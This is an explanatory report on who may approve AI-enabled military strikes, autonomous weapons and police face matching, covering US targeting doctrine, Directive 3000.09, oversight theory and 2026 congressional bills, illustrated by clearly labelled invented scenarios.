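# Who may authorise AI-enabled actions that affect human lives or privacy: qualifications, accountability and oversight of approving officials

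## What does it mean for an official to authorise an AI-enabled action?

Armed forces, police, hospitals and welfare agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out people, places and cases for action. The software may rank buildings as military targets, match a passer-by's face with a wanted person's photograph, or recommend that an insurer refuse a treatment. Laws and internal rules often require a human official, the approver, to agree before anyone acts on such an output. The hope is that the approver will notice when the software is wrong and can answer for what follows. Whether that hope is reasonable depends a good deal on what approvers approve and how much of the relevant information they can see.

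The word "authorise" covers at least three acts. System authorisation is approval to field or use an AI system at all. Action authorisation is approval of one particular strike, search, arrest or decision. Standing authorisation is approval in advance for a whole class of actions within set limits. An official may be involved in one and not the others. A defence minister who clears targeting software for use may never review an individual target. A night-duty officer who approves a strike had no say in buying the software and probably cannot withdraw it. A commander who switches an air-defence battery to automatic fire for six hours has authorised every interception in that period in advance, without seeing any of them.

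### Decision support, autonomy and the person watching

An AI decision-support system recommends or ranks options and leaves the action to a person. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human input. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, divide targeting into four phases: setting goals, finding targets and the means to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons operate only during the mission, while decision-support systems are also used in other phases, for instance to list people whose habits resemble those of suspected fighters. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person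 believes it and acts on it.

The label "autonomous weapon" describes how equipment is used more than the equipment itself. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the machine does. Blanchard and Bruun add that an operator who approves every recommendation with only nominal checks has in practice turned a decision-support system into an autonomous weapon.

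It also matters whether a person initiates an action or monitors it. An inattentive initiator only delays the action, whereas an inattentive monitor lets it go ahead, because the machine will proceed unless someone stops it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points out that people are bad at long stretches of passive watching. The monitor is also not strictly an approver, because the consent came earlier, from whoever activated the system under a standing authorisation.

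*Meaningful human command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes recording that earlier consent in a formal document, an "advance control directive". It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. Before signing, commanders would work with the weapon in trials and simulations. Engineers would slow down fast systems so that commanders could go through each decision, and speed up slow ones, such as an undersea surveillance craft, so that they could follow the pattern. This would let commanders deliberate while they have time. But Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems behave predictably enough for such a directive to hold, and Blanchard and Bruun warn that a judgement made before activation can go out of date when the surroundings change or the weapon runs for a long time. Care directives have the same weakness, but a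 commander's directive affects people other than the signer.

### An invented air strike

Suppose an air force uses decision-support software to find enemy command posts. Six months before the campaign, a senior defence official authorises the system. The official sees test results showing how often the software correctly identified command posts in old recordings, but doesn't see any targets. The campaign commander later looks at a map and a strategy and decides that command posts in one district are worth attacking. Each attack will still need its own approval.

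One night the software ranks a three-storey house first among forty candidates, because two phones linked to enemy officers have been there on five nights. An analyst looks at the score, the phone tracks and a satellite image, and approves the house for the target list. The analyst sees more of the raw evidence than anyone later in the chain, but looks mainly at what the software ranked near the top. A lawyer and a weapons specialist add their assessments. The file then goes to the target engagement authority, the commander empowered to approve an attack on a given target, who has ten minutes to review a two-page summary and an estimate of civilian deaths. The commander's approval is the action authorisation. The pilot sees the roof on a screen and can call off the attack if a child walks into the yard, but cannot tell who is indoors.

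Now suppose the officers sold both phones a week ago and the house belongs to the buyer's family. The defence official could not have known. The target engagement authority could have found out only if the summary gave the date of the last confirmed link between the phones and the officers. The analyst might have noticed if given time to study the calls. Everyone who approved the action could reasonably have assumed that someone else had checked.

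### An invented face match

Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance by face or other bodily features, without their taking part. Suppose a police force installs it at a railway station. The chief officer signs the system authorisation after reading the supplier's accuracy figures. An inspector approves the watchlist, which is the set of photographs the software compares with passing faces, and the threshold, which is the similarity score above which it raises an alert. The inspector sees the photographs and the reasons for including them, but not the people who will walk past. The inspector's approval is in effect a standing authorisation to scan all of those people.

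An alert shows an operator two pictures side by side with a score of 0.91. The operator judges them alike and radios a description to two officers at the exit. The officers see a man with a rucksack and hear "possible match, wanted for robbery". Their decision on whether to stop him is the action authorisation. Unlike the operator, they can observe his manner and ask for his name, but they don't know the score, the threshold or the age of the photograph.

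An officer who has heard only the supplier's false-alert rate will be far too confident in an alert at the exit. Suppose 50,000 people pass in a day, one of them is on the watchlist, and the software wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the rest. The supplier can truthfully advertise a false-alert rate of 0.01%, but the police should expect about five false alerts and, if the software catches the wanted person, one true one. Roughly five alerts in six would then be wrong.

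Police officers can end a mistaken stop with an apology after two minutes, but a pilot has no chance to correct an error after releasing a bomb. Some faults, however, cannot be seen by anyone on the spot. If the software raises false alerts more often for one ethnic group, the pattern appears only over weeks of records. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which looks for faults across many outputs, and compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. An approver usually works in real time and needs the other two kinds of oversight to find such patterns.

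### Automation bias

The analyst and the operator both see the machine's answer before forming their own. This exposes them to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when it is wrong. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) explains that the bias becomes more likely the better the system performs. If the software has been right for months, it is rational for busy operators to turn their attention to something else. The psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called the resulting habit "learned carelessness". Someone who sees a high score before the evidence also tends to notice the evidence that agrees with it, an effect known as anchoring.

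People also make the opposite mistake and override correct outputs, because they distrust the system or overrate their own judgement. A high rejection rate therefore does not prove that officials are checking carefully.

### What an effective overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They count a person as effective at this only if the person meets all four of the conditions they identify.

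Causal power is the ability to make a sufficient difference to the system or its effects. A working stop button provides it, but a broken one is what they call a "pseudo-option", as is an objection that colleagues ignore by default. In the air strike, the target engagement authority has causal power if a refusal sends the aircraft home, but not if headquarters routinely reverses refusals.

Epistemic access means knowing well enough what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what their effects would be. This knowledge need not be perfect. The commander with the out-of-date phone link lacked epistemic access, as do officers who think an alert is nearly always right.

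Self-control means the person can choose any available course of action and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep can remove it, and so can a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Sterz and colleagues still count a split-second lunge for the stop button as self-controlled.

Fitting intentions are intentions that suit the role. One example of someone who lacks them is a racist who oversees university admissions software and overrides its high rankings of applicants of colour. Such a person may still have all the power, knowledge and self-control the job needs.

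On this account, the conditions for effectiveness other than fitting intentions are also the conditions for moral responsibility, which gives the formula "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". An approver who lacked the power or knowledge to prevent a harm is therefore not morally responsible for failing to prevent it, even if they signed the approval and the institution appointed them mainly to have someone to blame. Legal responsibility can differ, as Sterz and colleagues caution. Their definition leaves open how much power or knowledge is "sufficient", which they defend on the ground that a factory robot and an admissions tool call for different amounts. That is fair, but anyone drafting a rule still has to specify the amount.

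### Meaningful human control

The four conditions describe a person, while the older principle of "meaningful human control", from the debate on autonomous weapons, concerns the whole arrangement of people and machines. It holds that humans should remain in control of decisions about lethal force, and morally responsible for them. Many governments and scholars embraced the principle before anyone had defined it precisely. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) supplied a theory of it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that having a human "in the loop" is not enough, since a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on controls very little. Their theory sets two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

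Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. The test comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. A system tracks the presence of children at a target if it would indicate children if they were there, and would not if they were absent. Both conditions cover situations that have not yet come up, so a good record does not prove that a system meets them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies very well but turned out to rely on the snow behind the wolves, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. At the railway station, the equivalent question is whether the alert would also have sounded for a different man with the same beard and glasses.

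Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold that person to account for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven show how this can fail without bad faith, as when the programmers know the software's limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the software. The air strike would fit that description if the supplier's engineers knew that second-hand phones made the ranking less reliable but the target engagement authority did not.

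Meeting both conditions does not make an action right. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of the attack and culpable for it.

Experts disagree about whether control requires a human decision for each attack. The philosopher Peter Asaro holds that an operator must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Roorda replies that commanders keep enough control if they follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before they deploy the weapon. In the terms used here, Asaro requires action authorisation and Roorda accepts standing authorisation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control need not be close in time or space, just as a drunk driver is responsible for a crash because of an earlier choice to drink. But they doubt that commanders today can know enough when they sign. A commander would have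 to judge, among other things, whether the weapon can obey the law in that particular place, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and whether staff could switch it off at once. Their position looks better because it allows standing authorisation in principle but makes its value depend on what the signatory understands.

Governments have not settled the question. In September 2026 a UN expert group agreed by consensus on a report that requires control and human judgement, according to its chair's presentation in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Turkey's delegate, in another United Nations transcript, said for the record that this requirement should not mean constant direct human control. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what the final text dropped,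 including predictability, explainability and traceability, all of which bear on the tracing condition. The chair's summary keeps a requirement that the weapons' anticipated effects be understandable. In November the member states gave themselves two years to develop an instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported.

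### Features that an institution can design

No institution can order an official to have epistemic access or fitting intentions. It can, however, arrange the job so that they are likely.

To have causal power, an approver needs the authority to stop an action by refusing it, and to pause the process and ask for more information. Higher-ranking officials tend to have more authority but less contact with the evidence. The target engagement authority could stop the strike, but the analyst had the phone tracks. One remedy would be to let the analyst halt a strike as well.

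Epistemic access and tracing both require competence, which consists of knowing the field and knowing how the particular system fails. Knowledge of the field helps a doctor recognise a wrong diagnosis, for example. To teach how the system fails, Sterz and colleagues suggest training that shows people its errors before they encounter them at work.

Independence protects an approver's intentions from competing duties and incentives. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must both hire the best candidates and correct unfairness in the software that ranks them. These duties conflict when fairness means inviting a lower-ranked candidate. A police inspector whose superiors judge them by arrest numbers would face a similar conflict. Approvers can also gain some independence from the machine by forming their own view of a case before seeing its output.

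An approver needs both time and information. A few seconds may be too short to understand a warning, and if the chance to override lasts only an instant, the approver also loses causal power. Gaube and colleagues ask whether the relevant cue is available, and whether the overseer notices it and reads it correctly. For the house with the second-hand phones, the summary had to show the date of the last confirmed link where the commander would look, and the commander had to know that a week-old link is weak.

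Accountability, the obligation to explain and justify one's conduct, may make approvers more attentive. But if approvers must file a report only when they override the software, they will tend to let doubtful outputs stand, so it would be sensible to ask for reasons in both cases. Accountability is also a poor substitute for real power to choose. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than participants with a meaningful choice.

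## Who authorises force when AI proposes the target?

A commander normally has to approve a planned attack, using a file prepared by intelligence officers, weapons specialists and lawyers. AI can now contribute to almost every part of that file. *Joint Targeting*, a Department of Defense manual (2018), gives the fullest public account of how a file reaches its approver in the American forces. According to Bloomberg News, the department revised its targeting doctrine in September 2024 and April 2026, but the 2018 edition is the latest available to the public, so current practice may differ in places.

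### From nomination to approval

The targeting cycle begins with the joint force commander, who leads the operation across all the services. Before anyone picks a target, the commander sets the operation's objectives and priorities, sets criteria for identifying targets, and decides whether to delegate the power to validate targets or approve the final list. An officer who later approves an attack under delegated authority works within limits the commander set, perhaps months earlier.

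The next stage is nomination. In the invented air strike, software ranked a family's house first among forty candidates because of two second-hand phones. Under the American procedure, analysts would open an electronic folder for intelligence, planning and legal information about the house. Once the folder met the command's quality standards, they would add the house to a list of candidate targets. Ranking software has a lot of influence at this stage because it affects which buildings get a folder.

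Verification consists of vetting and validation. In vetting, intelligence agencies review what the staff believe about a target. Vetting is optional, and its result does not bind the commander. The commander requests it for targets that seem at high risk of mischaracterisation or that may also have a civilian use, since vetting everything would leave the agencies less time for the risky cases. This is a sensible use of analysts' limited time, but it relies on the commander to recognise a doubtful target. A high machine score makes a target look less doubtful, so the target the software ranks highest might never be vetted.

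In validation, a board or similar body checks that the target fits the commander's guidance and that an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement (orders on when the military may use force). Military lawyers advise on these questions, and the commander decides. Valid targets go on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if conditions apply, such as a ban on cluster munitions. Hospitals, schools and other protected places belong on a separate no-strike list.

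Staff then match weapons to the target and estimate the collateral damage (harm to civilians and civilian property). The estimate holds only for a particular weapon and set of conditions, and small changes can make it wrong. The commander needs the estimate to judge proportionality, the legal rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

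Finally, the staff merge the nominations into one prioritised list and brief the commander, who can approve it, reject it or approve it with changes. That commander, or a subordinate with delegated power, is the target engagement authority. Staff condense each folder into a summary for the approver that covers the target, the weapon options, the damage estimate and the chance that the weapon will reach it. A commander who hears only the rationale for the overall plan and signs the list has not really considered each target on it.

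Checking continues after approval. Crews must keep identifying what they see until they fire, and planners must ask whether each target is still where they thought and still worth attacking. Intelligence agencies should also get another chance to raise concerns, especially if a long time has passed since validation. For the house with the second-hand phones, this would be the last good opportunity to ask who owns the phones now.

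Forces handle fleeting or unexpected targets through a faster process called dynamic targeting, whose steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The same law applies, but the target's file may hold less detail. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can sometimes complete the sequence by itself after a much shorter approval process. The approver therefore tends to have the least detailed files in the cases where faster software is most attractive.

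### How expected civilian harm moves a decision upwards

Each American theatre command, which runs operations in one region, has criteria for "sensitive" targets. If the staff expect collateral damage beyond those criteria, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Under the Department of Defense manual, a casualty estimate informs the decision whether to strike, but commanders must also use judgement.

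Under this rule, mistaking civilians for combatants can both justify an attack and keep it from senior officials, which matters a great deal for AI-proposed targets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a command refers upwards any strike expected to kill ten or more civilians. A family of seven lives in the targeted house, and four neighbours are close enough to die in the blast. The staff believe the seven are enemy officers, so they estimate four civilian deaths and leave the decision with the local commander. If they had recognised the family as civilians, they would have estimated eleven civilian deaths and had no lawful target.

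Escalation by expected harm is useful when everyone agrees on the facts but the acceptable level of harm is hard to judge, as with a strike on a real command post in a crowded street. It does little to prevent mistaken identity. Vetting is meant to do that, but it depends on someone doubting the identification.

### Who approves an autonomous weapon

The targeting cycle governs particular attacks. A separate policy, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), governs the authorisation of autonomous weapon systems. The Congressional Research Service (2026) dates its first version to November 2012. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, usually the stage after designers have reduced the main technical risks. Three must approve it again before fielding, when forces receive it for operational use.

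| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, training and doctrine allow it |
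| Control | The weapon should keep to the intended time and area, or else stop or ask the operator | Trained operators can understand the controls and switch functions on and off; engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | Tests have assessed performance under those conditions |
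| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

In the directive's glossary, "minimises" means only reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. The three reviewers must decide what is acceptable, and the directive sets no figure.

An approved weapon needs a new review if engineers substantially change its algorithms, or if commanders want to use it in different surroundings or against different targets. This protection is important because a machine that recognises tanks in a desert may do badly in a town. When the military need is urgent, however, any of the reviewing officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the whole process.

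Four kinds of weapon need no senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, are exempt. So are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, provided they fire at objects such as incoming missiles, not at people. A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles. The last exemption covers non-lethal systems, such as jammers, that act on equipment without physical impact.

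Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends on how the department intends to use it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that some weapons in service are able to act alone and count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict their use. An order could remove such a restriction without any change to the weapon. The directive forbids regional commanders to use a weapon outside its exemption without the senior approval, but they have to notice that the use falls outside the exemption.

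The directive applies only to weapons. Stand-alone software that recommends targets to an analyst therefore needs no approval from the three officials, even if hundreds of strikes depend on it. This is a large gap, because recommending targets is the main way AI now contributes to attacks. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* found no public evidence that the department uses any frontier AI model (one of the most capable general models) inside an autonomous weapon.

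Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the senior review works. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through it. At a briefing in January 2023, a defence official declined to tell campaigners whether any had done so since. Human Rights Watch also objected that it was unclear who decides that a weapon needs a review. Under the directive, the service that owns the weapon submits it, and a working group advises if asked. The service therefore makes the initial decision on whether the review applies, although it may have an interest in avoiding the delay.

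In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, published a survey on the Pentagon's AI projects in general. It covered ten officials from ten of the more than 300 projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The office that teaches staff about the principles had filled three of its ten posts. Ten answers cannot represent 300 projects, and some of the ten projects were at an early stage. But reviewers who must confirm that monitoring is in place before a system is fielded will depend on officials like these for the facts.

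### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central requirement is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary defines an autonomous weapon, a failure and an unintended engagement, but not appropriate human judgement.

The vagueness is deliberate. American diplomats reasonably argued to the UN expert group in 2018 that no single level of judgement suits every context. A sailor cannot approve each shot at a salvo of missiles that will arrive in twenty seconds, but a commander hunting for a headquarters may have days. Any fixed rule would be too strict for the ship or too lax for the headquarters. Michael Horowitz, the former official assigned to update the directive in 2022, told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that its drafters meant it to be adaptable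 to new technology.

The drawback is that it is hard to show that a weapon fails the test, because "appropriate" could mean a decision on every target or one decision to release a swarm over an area for two hours. The directive does not require a human operator "in the loop", although a Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive there has always been one. Its senior review is a way to get approval for weapons that can attack without one.

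The directive sets few requirements for the person who approves a particular use. People who authorise the use of a weapon must act with "appropriate care" and obey the law, the safety rules and the rules of engagement. The services must certify that operators have been trained in what the system can do. Commanders must have access to training that explains the system's limits, but the certification requirement does not mention commanders, so a commander could be less formally qualified on the system than its operator.

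### What changed in 2026

In April 2026 the department approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg News obtained the document and reported in June that a new chapter on the future of targeting foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter contrasts this with current practice, in which a human initiates the action. It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

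This would change the approver's job more than the wording suggests, because approvers would become monitors, and an attack could go ahead if they weren't paying attention. Whoever switched the system on would need to understand far more about what it might do than someone who approves a single strike.

The chapter is a forecast and gives nobody new powers. The document also warns against over-reliance on AI, keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war, and acknowledges that unambiguous ethical guidelines are needed, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", but did not define "critical".

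President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It gave the Secretary of War (the defence secretary's newer title) 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered annual reviews after that. The new version must ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command and "operational authorities". The memorandum does not specify who should approve a weapon, what the approver should know, or whether the senior review should continue.

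Under its paragraph on accountability, commanders and agency heads remain accountable for "these obligations", which concern free speech, ideological bias, lawful surveillance and civil liberties. The Council on Foreign Relations sees this as placing accountability where authority already lies. That is fair, but the paragraph adds nothing specific about an officer who approves a mistaken strike abroad. The document is more useful to approvers where it orders the creation, within 120 days, of a curriculum that teaches relevant staff the capabilities and limitations of current AI.

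No public sign of the new directive had appeared by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The department may have issued it quietly, as it did with the April doctrine, but as far as the public record shows, the 2023 text is still in force.

The delay may please some critics of the order. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) had written to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum to ask how the department would limit the risks if a quick rewrite shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Horowitz was less worried because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. He saw more value in a law that requires humans to make decisions on force, and the Senate's defence bill contains such a provision.

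Hegseth has also changed the incentives of some approvers. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo of 28 September on approvals to field counter-drone systems. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force. Legal reviews should take no more than ten days once the reviewers have the information, and officials are to grant interim approvals where tests suggest low or manageable risk. Commanders must weigh the danger of delay as well as that of use.

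There is a good reason for this, since troops without a working defence can die while an office reviews the paperwork. But an official now has to justify a refusal in writing to an outside body, and the summary of the memo mentions no equal duty for an approval. If approving is easier than refusing, officials will tend to approve doubtful systems. The memo affects which systems reach the field but does not change the rules for using them.

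### What allies ask of the approver

British policy uses the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement" for weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The Ministry of Defence explained in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) that this could mean real-time supervision or control through limits set beforehand. Britain thus openly accepts standing authorisation, whereas the American phrase merely does not rule it out. JSP 936, the ministry's 2024 rulebook on dependable AI, also requires defence organisations to appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, who answers for how the organisation develops and uses AI but does not approve individual strikes.

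NATO's 2021 principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and for clear human responsibility, but they do not specify the rank of the person responsible. Australia argued in a 2019 paper for the UN expert group that control builds up over a weapon's life, through legal review, design, testing, training and orders for its use. On that view, the officer who approves an attack is one safeguard among many, and control depends heavily on whether the earlier ones worked. None of these formulations sets a minimum time for a decision or lists the evidence an approver must see.

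Allies can also differ on what counts as a target. NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, defines a target as any area, object, person or group against which forces can use lethal or non-lethal means to create a particular effect. The United States recorded a reservation. Its own definition requires the target to perform a function for the enemy, and it reserves the right to follow its own doctrine in NATO operations. An American officer asked to approve a house as a target would therefore have to ask what it does for the enemy. That question is useful when an AI system made the recommendation, because a high score for "resembles a command post" does not establish what the house is used for.

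### Should the closest commander decide?

All these systems leave most approvals with a commander in the operational chain, often a junior one when targets are fleeting. Supporters can point out that the commander nearest the action has the most recent information. If a crew sees a child walk into the yard, a nearby commander can cancel the strike in seconds. A minister in the capital would be reading a summary written by the same staff, so a more senior signature would add very little knowledge.

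The volume of attacks is also a reason to let local commanders approve them. NOTUS reported that AI helped American forces carry out 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. A single senior official who had to approve them all would either delay the campaign or sign in batches, which is worse than openly delegating the decision to someone with time to look. Under the Department of Defense manual, joint force commanders are already expected to state how much risk is tolerable, so that commanders on the scene can decide quickly within that limit.

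But the closest commander is also the least independent. Their own soldiers may be under fire, and their superiors will judge them by whether the mission succeeds. They see their own targets but not the similar mistakes that the same software has made for other units, and they are unlikely to know how it performed in tests. Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, imagined a future in which AI determines targets and said that humans must "have the confidence" that it will deliver violence only where they intend (Associated Press, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). A commander in the field has to get that confidence from testing and monitoring that other people do.

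Being close to the target also doesn't help an officer when the error is in a database. American forces struck a girls' school in Iran that their records listed as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. And the "closest" officer is often closest only in rank. An officer who commands drones from another continent, for example, looks at the same screen as headquarters.

The case for letting the local commander decide is strongest when someone on the scene can see the error, as with the child in the yard. It is weak when records are stale or the same fault recurs across many targets. It would therefore make sense to let the closest commander refuse any strike but approve only some. Some strikes already need higher approval because of the civilian harm they could cause, and old evidence could be another reason to refer a decision upwards. If nobody had confirmed the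 link between the phones and the officers within the past, say, 48 hours, the local commander would have to obtain a fresh check or pass the file to someone who could order one.

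## What would the US bills of 2026 change about who signs?

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's own policy, so a defence secretary can rewrite it, as President Trump ordered in June 2026. A statute would be much harder to change. Members of Congress proposed several bills that year, which differ on what needs a signature, who should sign, and how senior that person should be.

Three Democrats introduced bills in the U.S. Senate. Elissa Slotkin introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* in March. In June, Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, and Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act of 2026*. In July, two Democrats and a Republican introduced the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* in the U.S. House of Representatives.

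The most likely route into law is the annual defence authorisation bill, which sets military policy and passes Congress nearly every year. Section 1647 of the Senate's version, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), sets out a detailed review process for AI in lethal operations. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) traces most of it to a bill by the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the Senate committee's Republican majority accepted. The House committee's shorter text would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). The new policy would have to include procedures for identifying who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending a use of force.

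Congress had not finished the defence bill by early December 2026. On 14 July, a motion to open debate in the Senate won only 50 of the 60 votes it needed. The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, cited military action involving Iran and the size of the budget, not AI, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise in mid-November, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Any of these bills that Congress has not enacted by 3 January 2027 will lapse. Reed is then in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee, so a provision like section 1647 could well return.

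| Text | Who approves | What they approve | Can they delegate? | What they must certify or check | Whom they tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | Secretary of Defense | A waiver, for up to a year at a time, of the ban on autonomous lethal force without appropriate human judgement | No | Extraordinary circumstances, and an error rate no higher than that of trained human operators | Congress, within 5 days |
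| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | A senior official whom the Secretary designates; Congress itself for most autonomous weapons | Operational use of "high-consequence" AI | Not below an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | In writing, that testing, legal review, override procedures, logging and training are in place | Armed services committees, 15 days before first use, or up to 48 hours after it in extraordinary circumstances |
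| HALO Act (Schiff) | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman, jointly; a "designated commander" for uses of force | Each weapon before development and before fielding; each engagement or class of engagements | No provision for it | That the commander keeps control, and that testing plans or results and a legal review support the weapon | Six congressional committees, to which the Secretary attests whether weapons already in use comply |
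| Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act (Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs) | A commander or operator of any rank | Intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled system | No rule | For five years, that a source not exclusively generated by AI supports the target | Armed services committees, in one report from the Secretary within a year |
| Senate defence bill, section 1647 | Under secretary for research and engineering, after consulting the vice chairman | Lethal autonomous weapons and AI used in lethal targeting, before prototyping or development and before fielding | Yes, the Secretary may name a designee of any rank | That commanders can exercise appropriate judgement, with legal review and monitoring | Defence committees, in an annual report |
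| House defence bill, committee text | Commanders or operators whom the Pentagon identifies | Uses of force involving autonomous or AI-enabled systems | Left to the new policy | Left to the new policy | Defence committees, within 30 days of a change to the directive (already law) |

### Which systems would need a signature

The current directive covers weapons but not stand-alone software that recommends targets. Gillibrand's bill would require a senior official's written approval for high-consequence uses, including "target recommendation for lethal operations", so it would cover the software that ranked the house with the second-hand phones. The bill is less clear about when Congress must be notified. The Pentagon would have to tell Congress before it first deploys a "category" of application, and a lawyer might argue that one notice about targeting software covers every later product of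 that kind.

Section 1647 also applies to AI that helps validate a target or supports the decision to attack it. But its exceptions include "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", which could exempt the same software. The drafters probably didn't intend this, since they presented the exceptions as categories of weapon, but the final text should make clear whether the software is covered. The HALO Act leaves this gap open because it exempts systems that are not weapons, as well as systems whose only purpose is to identify potential targets.

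Schiff's bill is stricter than Gillibrand's about weapons that can act alone but avoid senior review because doctrine restricts their use. Gillibrand's bill, like the directive, would exempt a semi-autonomous weapon from that review unless the Pentagon intends it to operate autonomously in some mode. Schiff's would exempt the weapon only if it can't operate autonomously, so an order could no longer turn an unreviewed weapon into an autonomous one.

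### Who would approve a system

The HALO Act would write into law a review by three senior officials, much like the present one but without the waiver for urgent needs. Section 1647 of the Senate committee's text, which Liang describes as codifying the existing review, would weaken it by letting a single under secretary, or a designee with no minimum rank, give approval alone. The vice chairman would only have to be available for consultation, and the under secretary for policy would no longer take part. The remaining under secretary is responsible for research and engineering, and so has a professional interest in seeing new technology succeed. The Pentagon could keep three signatures as a matter of policy, but the statute would not require them.

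The Senate text would add a three-year limit to each verification, so officials would have to re-examine a weapon even if its surroundings had changed too slowly for anyone to notice.

Gillibrand's bill would ban autonomous weapons except for certain defensive and non-lethal ones. The Secretary would have to certify each of these to Congress 30 days before fielding it. For any other autonomous weapon, Congress would have to pass a joint resolution naming the weapon and its mission, and the permission would expire after three years.

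Slotkin's bill creates no new approver for ordinary cases. It requires other uses of AI in autonomous weapons to comply with the directive "dated January 25, 2023", so a later, looser version of the directive would not relax the legal requirement. The bill's main change to who signs is its waiver, which only the Secretary could grant. Congress would have to be notified within five days, compared with the 30 days existing law allows for a waiver under the directive. The bill's waiver is also broader, because it would let the Secretary set aside the requirement of appropriate human judgement, whereas the deputy secretary can currently waive the senior review.

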